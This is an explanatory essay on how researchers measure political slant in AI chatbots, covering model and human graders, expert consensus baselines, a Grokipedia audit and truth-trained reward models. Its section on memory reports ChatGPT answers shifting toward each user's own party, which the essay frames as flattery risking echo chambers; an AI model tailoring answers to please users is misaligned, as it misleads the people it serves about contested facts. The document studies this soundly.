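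A more useful check compares model graders with people. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three models rated the same 100 political answers from -3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The correlation between the people's average ratings and the models' was 0.626, which means the models' ratings account for about 39 percent (0.626 squared) of the variation in the people's. The researchers chose the kind of answer on which the models agreed least, so the models may do better on other kinds. Chance variation in the ratings of only three people would also lower the correlation.

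As with Rozado's scores for news outlets, a correlation can't show that the zero is in the right place. To check that, researchers need to know whether people also see no slant in the answers that models score as zero.

Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI couldn't yet predict users' perceptions accurately. He suggested that companies occasionally survey small groups of users and train models on the responses. That seems a sensible compromise, and newer models may already predict perceptions better. But the surveys would have to continue, because readers' ideas of what is slanted can change.

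### When partisans read the same text

People with strong views on a subject often think that balanced coverage of it favours their opponents, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students at Stanford the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut's Palestinian refugee camps. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the coverage was biased against their own side. The pro-Israeli students estimated that 16 percent of the references to Israel were favourable and 57 percent unfavourable, while the pro-Arab students estimated 42 percent favourable and 26 percent unfavourable.

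Partisanship can affect judgments of much simpler material. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) told survey respondents about small falls in unemployment and inflation, and asked whether each had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. Some questions mentioned President Obama, a Democrat, and others mentioned the Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 (worse) to 100 (better), people rated identical figures 5.2 to 9.5 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party. The experiments measured views of the economy, not slant, but they show why it helps to hide the models' names. Researchers can't hide every partisan cue, because many political answers have to mention parties and politicians.

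Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans that the chatbots' answers leaned left. The hostile media effect alone doesn't explain this, because it should have led Democrats to say that the answers leaned right. Their agreement makes the left slant more credible, since Democrats had no obvious partisan motive to report it. The effect may still have influenced the size of the scores, because Republicans consistently saw more left slant than Democrats did.

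When Democrats and Republicans disagree about which way an answer leans, the overall rating depends on how much weight each group receives. Suppose Democrats rate an answer +0.10 on average, slightly to the right, and Republicans rate it -0.20, to the left.

| Weight of Democrats / Republicans | Combined perceived slant |
|---|---|
| 30% / 70% | -0.11 |
| 50% / 50% | -0.05 |
| 70% / 30% | +0.01 |

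A company that weighted readers to match its own users could therefore get a different result from one that weighted them to match the electorate. This problem mostly doesn't affect Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's finding. Both parties saw a left slant in the models of seven companies, so the average would lean left however the parties were weighted. The late-summer run is less clear-cut, because Democrats saw a left slant in only three of the five models that Hall lists.

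Researchers could avoid weighting by requiring an answer that neither party's supporters see as slanted. On some subjects, though, there may be no such answer, just as there may have been no news report about Beirut that would have satisfied both groups of students. The alternative is to give the parties equal weight and look for an answer that each party's supporters think is slanted towards the other party by the same amount. This is a version of the party midpoint based on readers' perceptions instead of the parties' policies, and it can move whenever one party's supporters become more suspicious of the media or of AI.

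### Accurate answers that look slanted

Readers may also see a true statement as slanted. If an answer correctly says that a policy failed, the policy's supporters may call the answer biased. Deleting the statement would make the answer seem more neutral, but it would also make it less informative. Hall accepts this limit. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" because users may think a wrong answer is neutral or a correct one is not. His essay mentions an incident from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

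Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their own results don't have this problem, because they chose topics that mainly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve. They add that Democrats and independents saw slant on many topics too, so the results can't just reflect Republicans objecting to unwelcome facts.

The reply is only partly convincing. People's opinions on some of the topics, including tariffs, gun control and school vouchers, depend partly on factual questions such as who pays for a tariff or whether vouchers improve pupils' results. Even the death penalty question involves a factual dispute about whether it deters crime. Agreement between the parties doesn't rule out the problem either, since a Democrat may mark an accurate statement as left-leaning because it sounds like something Democrats say.

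The researchers could test this by removing the factual claims from some answers and asking new readers to rate the rest. If the new readers saw the same slant, the facts were probably not its source. Hall and his colleagues plan a related test, using questions on which the facts are clear. He thinks a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might by itself strike readers as biased.

### When each user gets a different answer

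Showing the same answers to a large panel makes sense if users normally see those answers, but chatbots can now remember a user's earlier conversations and adapt to them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) presents preliminary results from a Princeton University audit of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine during the four days before the 2026 midterm elections.

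Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts, asking each one twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Two model graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from -3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without information about which memory setting had produced it.

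ChatGPT's answers vary even when the user and question stay the same, so the researchers used the gap in slant between two memory-off answers as a baseline. The gap between memory-on and memory-off answers was 0.12 standard deviations larger than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift was usually subtle and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT openly endorsed a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

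The audit used models rather than readers to grade the answers, but Hall's objection to model graders has less force here because the result is a difference between ratings. If the graders placed every answer half a point too far left, subtracting one rating from another would remove the error. It is still unclear whether users would notice the small change the audit measured.

According to the audit's summary, personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but the figure of 0.12 shows only that memory changes the slant. In one published example, turning memory on changed the rating from -1.5 to 0 for a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was drug costs. In another, it changed the rating from 0 to -3 for a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy, and the personalised answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Both answers moved towards the user's side, but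 on the graders' scale the first became more neutral and the second less neutral.

Both changes might count as improvements if the baseline is each user's own views. That baseline has some merit because it respects the user's judgment, and no majority, party or developer decides what everyone should hear. OpenAI says it aims to keep ChatGPT objective by default, "with the user in control". Hall sees some appeal in companies offering models with different political views, because then no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone.

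The drawback of this baseline is that a model can score as unbiased by flattering users. Suppose one user's views are at -4 and another's are at +4. If a model matches its answer to each user's views, its bias is zero in both conversations, although the two answers are opposite. If it gives both users the same balanced answer, at 0, its bias is +4 with the first and -4 with the second. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that personalisation carries "a real danger" of creating echo chambers, in which users hear what they want to hear.

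Users may not want this kind of matching anyway. In Hall's survey data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own side higher than their opponents rated them, but lower than unslanted ones. People may behave differently when choosing a chatbot for themselves than when rating answers in a survey.

A user's political views are more useful as an instruction to the model than as a baseline for measuring bias. If someone asks for a conservative case against a tax, a one-sided essay is a good answer because that is what they requested. The Princeton participants made no such request, but ChatGPT's answers still moved towards their party. On factual questions, using each user's beliefs as the baseline would be wrong, because a model would have to repeat people's mistakes to count as unbiased.

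## Can expert consensus be the neutral point?

On factual questions, researchers can set the neutral point at the expert consensus, the view shared by a large majority of qualified specialists in the field. Most people can't check the evidence on atmospheric physics or housing markets. Specialists have read the studies, know the weaknesses of the methods and can build a reputation by exposing one another's mistakes. Their shared view is sometimes wrong, but on technical questions it is usually more accurate than the median voter's.

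This baseline also gives factual errors a political direction. Suppose economists estimate that a policy eliminated 100,000 jobs. A model's answer of 20,000 would err in favour of the policy's supporters, and an answer of 300,000 would err in favour of its opponents.

### How do researchers measure agreement?

The most direct method is to survey the field. In 2021 Krista Myers and colleagues asked 2,780 Earth scientists about the cause of global warming. About 91 percent said it was mostly human activity, as did 98.7 percent of the 153 whose publication records confirmed them as climate experts.

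Literature reviews measure consensus by counting papers instead of people. John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers from 1991 to 2011, and reported in 2013 that 97 percent of those that took a position endorsed the claim that humans are causing global warming. Of all the abstracts, about a third endorsed the claim, fewer than 1 percent rejected it, and two-thirds took no position. Critics prefer the one-third figure, but an abstract that takes no position is weak evidence of doubt, because researchers rarely restate what their readers already accept.

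Assessment bodies weigh the evidence in the literature instead of counting papers. Hundreds of scientists write each major report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and governments, including those of oil exporters, approve its summary line by line. In 2021 the panel called human influence on warming "unequivocal". All three methods lead to the same answer on climate change, although their weaknesses differ.

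Standing panels put new questions to the same experts over many years. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. Members say how far they agree with a statement and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Since September 2022 the statements have used only two words to describe the size of an effect: "measurable," meaning its direction is clear, and "substantial," meaning it is large enough to matter.

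The Clark Center's *Housing in New York* asked economists whether a four-year rent freeze on all the city's rent-stabilised apartments would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Of the 41 who answered, 32 disagreed, six were uncertain and three agreed. The share who disagreed is 78 percent if votes count equally and 87 percent if they are weighted by confidence. Weighting by confidence makes sense if the most confident members know the subject best, but they may not. In *Silicon Experts* (2026), Gürdal and Torul found that panellists who reported the highest confidence gave the panel's most common answer less often than those who reported moderate confidence.

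### Which party likes the answer?

In the United States, people associate the claim that humans are warming the climate with the left. A model that repeats the claim may sound left-leaning to some readers, but it matches the expert consensus. Giving the opposite view equal space would be false balance.

Economists' consensus on rent control leans the other way politically, because the policy's usual critics in America are conservatives. In a 2012 poll, just 2 percent of leading economists agreed that rent-control laws had had a positive effect on the supply and quality of affordable housing (Fortune, 2025). The Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* describes a later poll about the Biden administration's proposal to cap annual rent rises at 5 percent for large landlords. Weighted by confidence, 72 percent said the cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments available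 to rent over ten years, and 7 percent disagreed. In the New York poll, 33 of the 41 economists thought a rent freeze would substantially deter private housing investment.

The parties' positions on tariffs have changed. In 1993, most House Republicans voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement, while most House Democrats voted against it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that by January 2026, 71 percent of Republicans approved of the Trump administration's tariff increases and 93 percent of Democrats disapproved. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, says that Democratic opposition to freer trade has almost disappeared since 2015.

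Economists' views on who pays for tariffs have been much steadier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that 95 percent of economists in a 2024 Clark Center poll agreed that consumers in the country that imposes a tariff bear a substantial part of it. Research on the 2025 tariffs supports this view. The Fiscal Times' *Americans Are Paying About 90% of the Cost of Trump's Tariffs* (2026) cites estimates of about 90 percent from Federal Reserve researchers, 96 percent from Germany's Kiel Institute and 95 percent from the Congressional Budget Office. The public is less united. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs*, 59 percent of Democrats call a tariff a tax on foreign products that Americans buy, while 51 percent of Republicans call it a fee that foreigners pay.

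A model that consistently gave economists' consensus answer would have sounded like a free-market Republican in the 1990s and would sound like a Democrat now. Its measured lean would have switched sides if the neutral point were the midpoint between the parties, but would have stayed at zero if the neutral point were expert consensus.

### Agreement on facts and agreement on policies

Experts can agree about what a policy does and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Each of the findings above leaves at least one value question open.

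| Finding | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Humans are warming the climate | How much should people pay now to protect later generations? |
| Rent control reduces the supply of housing | How much should the security of current tenants count against the needs of people still looking for a home? |
| Americans bear most of the cost of US tariffs | Are higher prices worth paying to rely less on China? |

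Several economists who opposed New York's rent freeze said it would help current tenants. A voter who cares most about those tenants can accept everything the economists say about supply and still support the freeze. This may partly explain why rent control is popular with people who aren't economists. Müller's *Why Do People Demand Rent Control* cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans rated their country's rent control favourably.

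Experts can also agree on one fact about a policy but be unsure of its overall effect. *Tariffs in 2025* found that US importers paid about 90 percent of the cost, but put the net effect on national welfare between a loss of 0.13 percent of GDP and a gain of 0.10 percent. Consumers lost, the government gained revenue, and the data could not show whether foreign exporters had cut their prices enough to produce a net gain. According to the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025), economists at a 2025 conference still expected tariffs to damage the American economy but debated how much. A chatbot can state firmly who pays most of the tariffs, but should be more tentative about the total damage.

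A single policy, such as the minimum wage, can raise questions of both fact and values. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office examined a proposal to raise the federal minimum to $15 an hour by 2025. It estimated that 17 million workers would get a raise and that 1.3 million others would lose their jobs. It gave a two-thirds chance that job losses would fall between about zero and 3.7 million.

On the central estimate, there would be about 13 raises for every lost job. Someone who thinks ten raises make up for one lost job would support the proposal, and someone who thinks it takes 20 would oppose it, although both accept the CBO's figures. If 3.7 million people lost their jobs, there would be fewer than five raises for each lost job, and both would oppose the proposal. But no estimate of job losses can show whether ten or 20 is the right number.

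Panels sometimes vote on values as well. In 2013 the Clark Center's panel considered raising the minimum wage to $9. About a third of its members agreed that this would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and about a third disagreed. Nearly half thought the benefits outweighed the costs enough to make it a desirable policy, and about one in ten disagreed. Economists know more than most people about the effects of such a policy, but they have no special authority on how much one worker's job should count against another's pay. The vote on desirability is therefore a poor baseline for a chatbot, even though it was less evenly split.

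### Measuring models against economists

Gürdal and Torul put 885 statements from the Clark Center's panels to 15 models and compared their answers with 45,983 responses from economists. They used the panel's most common answer to each statement as the baseline. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave exactly this answer most often, in 65 percent of cases, and Grok 4.1 least often, in 45 percent. The economists gave it 52 percent of the time on average, and 13 of the 15 models exceeded that rate.

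Using the panel's most common answer as the baseline implies a consensus even where none exists. If 40 percent of the economists agree, 35 percent are uncertain and 25 percent disagree, the baseline is "agree", and a model that answers "uncertain" counts as wrong. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this limitation. They also found that models matched the panel less well on questions that divided the economists, for which the baseline is least meaningful.

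Published findings are another possible baseline. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. They focused on 878 cases in which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results and the published finding matched one side's expectation. They used four language models to classify what each side would expect, and two economics professors approved more than 90 percent of a sample of these classifications.

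The published findings supported the intervention side in 57.7 percent of the cases. Of the models' predictions that matched either side, 59.5 percent favoured intervention. That is 9.5 points above an even split, but only 1.8 points above the share in the published findings.

The models were right more often when the finding supported intervention (70.3 percent) than when it supported markets (59.8 percent). Lee and colleagues interpret this gap as ideological bias, and it persisted after they matched the cases for difficulty. But a model could produce much of the gap by guessing in line with the published record. A model that knew the answer in half the cases and split its guesses on the rest 58 to 42 in favour of intervention would be right in 79 percent of the intervention cases and 71 percent of the market ones. The gap also varied by subject, from 20.2 points on healthcare to 1.0 on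 trade, and two recent Claude models did slightly better on the market cases.

Gürdal and Torul found a lean in the other direction. Of the 15 models they tested, 13 gave written reasoning closer to that of the panel's market-oriented economists than to that of economists who favour more intervention. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so they don't contradict each other. But the meaning of "biased relative to economists" depends on whether the baseline is a panel's votes, the reasoning of particular members or individual findings in journals. Individual findings are the least like a consensus, since they can surprise specialists. In *EconCausal* (2025), which introduced the collection that Lee and colleagues used, three economists scored below the models on one task that involved predicting findings, although each answered only ten questions.

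### Do experts' politics affect their findings?

The main objection to this baseline is that many experts are on the left. In 2020 Mitchell Langbert and Sean Stevens reported 8.5 registered Democrats for every registered Republican in a sample of 12,372 professors at leading American colleges. The ratio was about 3 to 1 in economics and 42 to 1 in anthropology. If professors' politics influence what they study, which methods they choose and which papers they accept, the expert consensus could lean left too. A model that matched that consensus would then have the same lean, but its measured bias would be zero.

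These ratios show how professors vote, but not whether politics changes their results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for such an effect in an earlier experiment with 158 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists. The researchers first said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Then, in 71 teams, they all used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes.

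The teams produced 1,253 estimates, most of them close to zero. Among teams that opposed immigration, 11.9 percent of estimates showed a statistically significant fall in support, compared with 2.8 percent among teams that favoured it. Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the difference in average results to five decisions about how to analyse the data. Other researchers in the experiment, who didn't know which team had chosen which method, rated moderate teams' methods higher than those of teams on either side.

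Education Next's *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink?* used this result to argue that shared politics skews even quantitative research. However, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the result to a coding error that effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau have published a response, so the dispute isn't over. Ideology may still have had an effect, since one is harder to detect when few of the teams opposed immigration.

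Politics may also affect which findings pass peer review. Borjas and Breznau cite an experiment in which Norwegian researchers assessed an invented study with a randomly chosen conclusion. The researchers rated the same research design more highly when the conclusion suited the left.

Defenders of expert consensus can reply that shared data, published methods and replication limit how far researchers can bend results. For example, Auspurg and Brüderl were able to reproduce the original numbers and find the error when they reanalyzed the data. These safeguards work less well if nobody in a field wants to challenge a popular result.

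Another reply is that experts often reach conclusions that the left dislikes. Rent control is one example, and the 2024 poll that found broad agreement on tariffs contains others. The economists in that poll disagreed with both presidential candidates, rejecting Donald Trump's account of who pays for tariffs and Kamala Harris's suggestion that price gouging had made groceries expensive.

Conclusions that go against a field's politics deserve particular confidence. Suppose (with invented figures) that a left-leaning field reaches the left's conclusion 95 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false, and reaches the right's conclusion otherwise. A consensus for the left's conclusion is then about three times as likely if that conclusion is true than if it is false (95/30), while a consensus for the right's conclusion is 14 times as likely (70/5). The field's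 left-wing conclusions are still evidence, though its lean makes them weaker evidence.

### Which experts, and when?

Whoever chooses the field can influence the answer. In a 2021 survey of Earth scientists, agreement on climate change was higher among those who specialised in it. That is a reason to ask people who publish on the exact question, but most people who publish on astrology are astrologers, and they would endorse it. The field therefore also needs methods that outsiders can test, and someone has to judge whether it has them.

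Some questions span several fields. The Clark Center has asked its economists whether business ties between Ukraine, Russia and the United States would make a peace agreement substantially more stable. Economists can estimate the effect on trade, but historians and international relations specialists may know more about why peace agreements fail.

A consensus can also be overturned. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before accepting it in the 1960s. Economists have changed their minds about the minimum wage too. In a survey published in 1979, 90 percent agreed, at least with reservations, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. By 2013 the Clark Center's panel was split on a similar question, after new studies in the 1990s found little or no job loss in some cases. The surveys used different wording and different economists, so the change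 may be smaller than it looks. Still, with expert consensus as the baseline, a model that repeated the 1979 view would have counted as neutral then and right-leaning in 2013.

Before the new studies, an AI answer could reasonably include the statement that economists expected job losses. It should also have included how strong the evidence was, so that users could tell a well-tested finding from a widespread opinion. Because expert consensus can change, a bias score based on it should include a date, as should a ranking by perceived slant.

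### Wikipedia's rule and the Grokipedia audit

When experts disagree, Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to cover all significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. If most good sources support one explanation and a sizeable minority supports another, the article should give more space to the first and attribute the second to the people who hold it. A view that almost no reliable source supports may get no space at all. Opinion polls and the editors' own beliefs don't affect how much space a view should get.

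Under this rule, editors don't have to declare a consensus on every question, and they can apply it to disputes about values by reporting who holds each view. But they must decide which sources are reliable, and that largely determines how much weight each view gets. If they exclude a newspaper that often expresses one view, that view will look less prominent. Elon Musk makes this complaint about Wikipedia. He says it has become an extension of "legacy media propaganda" by treating such media as valid sources. In October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative.

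In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (July 2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four model graders rated each article from -2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). They used a definition of neutrality that drew on Wikipedia's rule and called for fair and proportionate coverage of significant views, no exaggeration of fringe ones, and an impartial tone.

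| Grader | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 15% |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% |

All four graders, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia. On average, 39 percent of Grokipedia's ratings showed bias, but the graders differed so much in strictness that this average is not very informative by itself.

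Vlahos and colleagues also matched the politicians with experts' ratings of their parties. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia was more favourable to politicians from parties that support this equality or more open immigration.

Using Wikipedia's own standard could have tilted the test in Wikipedia's favor. To check, the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. The graders gave the same rating 86 percent of the time, so the definition made little difference. But developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so the graders may have already learned to treat its style as neutral, and removing the definition wouldn't change that.

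The audit had no independent measure of how favourable each article should be, and an article that makes a successful minister look good may be accurate. But both encyclopedias cover the same people, so differences in politicians' records can't explain why Grokipedia favours the economic right more than Wikipedia does.

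## Does reality have a liberal bias?

When the evidence on a question supports one party's position, an accurate answer does too. Some people therefore respond to complaints about left-leaning chatbots by saying that "reality has a liberal bias".

The line comes from a joke the comedian Stephen Colbert told at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in April 2006. He spoke near President George W. Bush, in character as a conservative pundit who trusted his gut over books. The transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Stephen Colbert’s Blistering Performance Mocking Bush and the Press* shows that he was talking about opinion polls. Bush's approval rating was 32 percent, and Colbert said that "guys like us" ignore polls because they only reflect what people are thinking in "reality", and "reality has a well-known liberal bias".

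In the joke, then, "reality" meant public opinion. In debates about AI it usually means the facts, and the line combines three claims:

- More disputed facts favour the left than the right.
- AI models lean left because they are accurate.
- A lean that comes from accuracy is not bias.

Each could be true without the others. Most disputed facts might favour the left, for example, while models lean left for some unrelated reason.

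### When accuracy produces a lean

A numerical example can test the claim that a lean caused by accuracy is not bias. Suppose a researcher asks models to judge 100 disputed factual claims, and the correct answer favours the left on 60 of them and the right on 40. A model that judges every claim correctly leans left by 20 points if the baseline is an even split. To reach an even split, it would have to give at least ten wrong answers.

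| Model (invented) | Accuracy when the truth favours the left | Accuracy when the truth favours the right | Left / right answers | Left lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 60 / 40 | 20 |
| Forced to an even split | 83% | 100% | 50 / 50 | 0 |
| Equal error rates | 90% | 90% | 58 / 42 | 16 |
| Unequal error rates | 95% | 85% | 63 / 37 | 26 |

The claim holds for the perfect model. Its 20-point lean comes entirely from the facts, and removing it would make the model worse. Under US government purchasing rules, models should be both truthful and neutral, but no model could be both in this case if "neutral" meant an even split.

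But the claim doesn't justify every model's lean to the left. The model in the last row leans left by 26 points, and that number alone doesn't show how much of the lean comes from accuracy and how much from bias. The error rates are more informative. The model gets 5 percent of the questions wrong when the truth favours the left and three times as many, 15 percent, when it favours the right.

Measuring only a model's lean can also miss unequal error rates. Suppose 60 of 100 truths are on the left's side and 40 are on the right's. A model with 90 percent accuracy on the left's truths and 85 percent on the right's would make six errors in each direction, so it would lean by 20 points, the same as a perfect model. A five-point gap in accuracy might not come from a political preference, though. Guessing in line with the overall 60 to 40 split could produce it, as with Lee and colleagues' economic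 predictions.

Error rates also miss slant that comes from leaving facts out. A model could judge all 100 claims correctly and then, in an essay on immigration, mention only the true ones that help one side. Equal error rates are therefore good evidence that a model judges facts fairly, but not that it is fair in choosing which ones to mention.

### Who chose the claims?

The split of 60 to 40 depends on who chose the 100 claims. Suppose someone replaced 20 claims about climate change and vaccines, where the truth favours the left, with 20 about rent control and the safety of nuclear power, where it favours the right. The split would then be 40 to 60, and a perfect model would lean right by 20 points. The model with unequal error rates would lean right by 6 points, although it would still be three times as likely to miss a truth that favours the right as one that favours the left.

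The same problem arises with real claims. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (2023), Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues asked 500 Americans to judge 140 headlines. They adapted the true ones from mainstream outlets such as CNN, NPR and Fox News, and took the false ones from earlier studies and fact-checking sites.

| | Favourable to Democrats | Favourable to Republicans |
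|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 39 | 31 |
| False headlines | 16 | 54 |

If debunking a false headline helps the other party, the correct verdict helped Democrats on 93 headlines (39 + 54) and Republicans on 47 (31 + 16). A perfect fact-checker would therefore lean left by 33 points on this set. Dobbs and colleagues say the imbalance resembles the current media environment, but they also repeated their analyses on a balanced set of 64 headlines, 16 of each kind, on which a perfect fact-checker would have no lean.

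Which set is better depends on the question. The balanced set is better for comparing how well people reason, because neither party's supporters can score highly just by believing what suits them. The larger set may be closer to what people encounter, and so more relevant to whether reality favours the left. But fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, and a conservative can object that they spend more time on the right's mistakes than on the left's.

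Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, showed how much the choice of headlines can matter even in a balanced set. An earlier experiment had found that Hillary Clinton's supporters were better than Donald Trump's at telling 12 true headlines from 12 false ones. Clemm von Hohenberg drew 500 random subsets of 16 headlines, each half true and half false. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2 percent of them. With a slightly different list, the original experiment might well have found no significant difference.

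There are also topics on which the left is less accurate than the right. In a survey late in 2020, 41 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans thought that at least half of people infected with COVID-19 needed hospital treatment. The real figure was between 1 and 5 percent. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, liberals were the least accurate group at estimating what people on each side care about morally. *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media* suggests that findings of greater error among conservatives may result more from the issues researchers chose than from innate differences between the groups.

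### Who shares more false claims?

Researchers can't list every disputed fact, but they can measure which party's supporters share more falsehoods. If false claims that help the right circulate more widely than those that help the left, a chatbot that fact-checks the claims users bring to it will contradict the right more often.

*Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half with one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

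This gap could reflect bias at Twitter or differences in what the users posted. To find out which, the researchers collected ratings of 60 news sites from eight professional fact-checkers and, separately, from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have suspended more of Trump's supporters, just as a perfectly accurate model leans left when most of the true statements lean left.

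Reason, a libertarian magazine, acknowledges the worry that "misinformation" is a vague category that can disguise bias, but notes that the researchers addressed it with ratings from 970 Republicans and Democrats. Those ratings are a good answer to the complaint that only liberal experts find the right's sources unreliable. But the study measured the reputation of websites rather than the truth of individual claims, and an unreliable site can publish an accurate story. David Rand, a co-author, also warns that the users were not representative of Americans and that the study covered a particular period.

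*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looks at individual posts instead, using Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts they consider misleading. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so a note that pleases only one side should not appear.

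Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes in English on posts by people whose politics the researchers could infer.

| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of helpful notes | 30% | 70% |

Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many of the posts with helpful notes, although Democrats posted more on X overall. The middle row matters most because it shows that a larger share of proposed notes passed on Republican posts than on Democratic ones. That share should have been smaller if left-leaning users had simply been proposing weak notes on Republican posts.

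This is stronger evidence than a count by fact-checkers, but it has gaps. X's system can reject one-sided notes, but a misleading post goes uncorrected if nobody writes a note. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) argues that the system also leaves too many divisive posts without notes. Those posts are the most relevant here, and the missing notes could skew the results in favour of either party. The results also vary by topic. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 82 percent of those on health and 64 percent of those on the economy.

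American politicians differ in the same direction. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, 5.9 percent of the links that Republican politicians posted in 2016–2018 went to untrustworthy sites, compared with 11.3 percent in 2020–2022. For Democrats, the share fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The Republican share almost doubled in four years, so the size of the gap isn't a fixed property of conservatism.

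Together, these studies make it likely that in recent years more of the false political claims circulating on American social media have favoured the right. This supports a narrow version of the claim that reality favours the left. The finding doesn't extend to other countries or decades, or to questions that rarely appear in viral posts, such as the effect of rent control on housing supply.

### Do both sides reason with equal bias?

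Psychologists disagree about whether conservatives are also more biased in how they reason. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments in which people judged information that was the same except for which side it helped. For example, people might rate the methods of a study on gun control after reading that it supported either their own view or the opposite one. Ditto and colleagues concluded that bias is bipartisan, because liberals and conservatives both gave higher ratings to information that helped their own side, and by almost the same amount (average correlations of 0.235 and 0.255).

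Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this was a false equivalence. They argued that a reasonable use of prior knowledge can look like bias in such experiments. Someone with good reason to believe that smoking causes cancer should be suspicious of a study that finds it harmless. They also pointed to other research in which conservatives scored higher on traits such as dogmatism.

Even if Ditto and colleagues are right, equal bias would not necessarily produce equal accuracy. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each believe every headline that favours their party and reject all the others. They are equally biased, but on Dobbs and colleagues' full set of 140 headlines, the Democrat would judge about 66 percent correctly and the Republican about 34 percent. On the balanced set, each would judge about half correctly.

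Clemm von Hohenberg's main experiment illustrates the difference between bias and accuracy. He sampled 80 news items at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites, then asked 1,393 Americans how accurate each was. Conservatives were worse at telling true items from false ones, but liberals' judgments depended more on whether an item suited their politics. Both differences were modest. Dobbs and colleagues also found Democrats more accurate overall, though on a balanced set of items Republicans were slightly better at knowing when they might be wrong.

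Part of the gap in accuracy between liberals and conservatives may come from motivation rather than ability. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports that motivating people to be accurate closed a substantial part of this gap, by improving their judgments of true headlines but not of false ones.

### Does training on facts move a model left?

Evidence about people can't show why models lean left, but one experiment seems to bear on this directly. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train an assistant to prefer high-scoring ones. They trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using four collections: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions,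 and simple facts and falsehoods that other models had written.

Three model sizes and four collections gave 12 combinations. The team then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually showed a bigger gap. The models' preference for left-leaning statements was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but they preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty.

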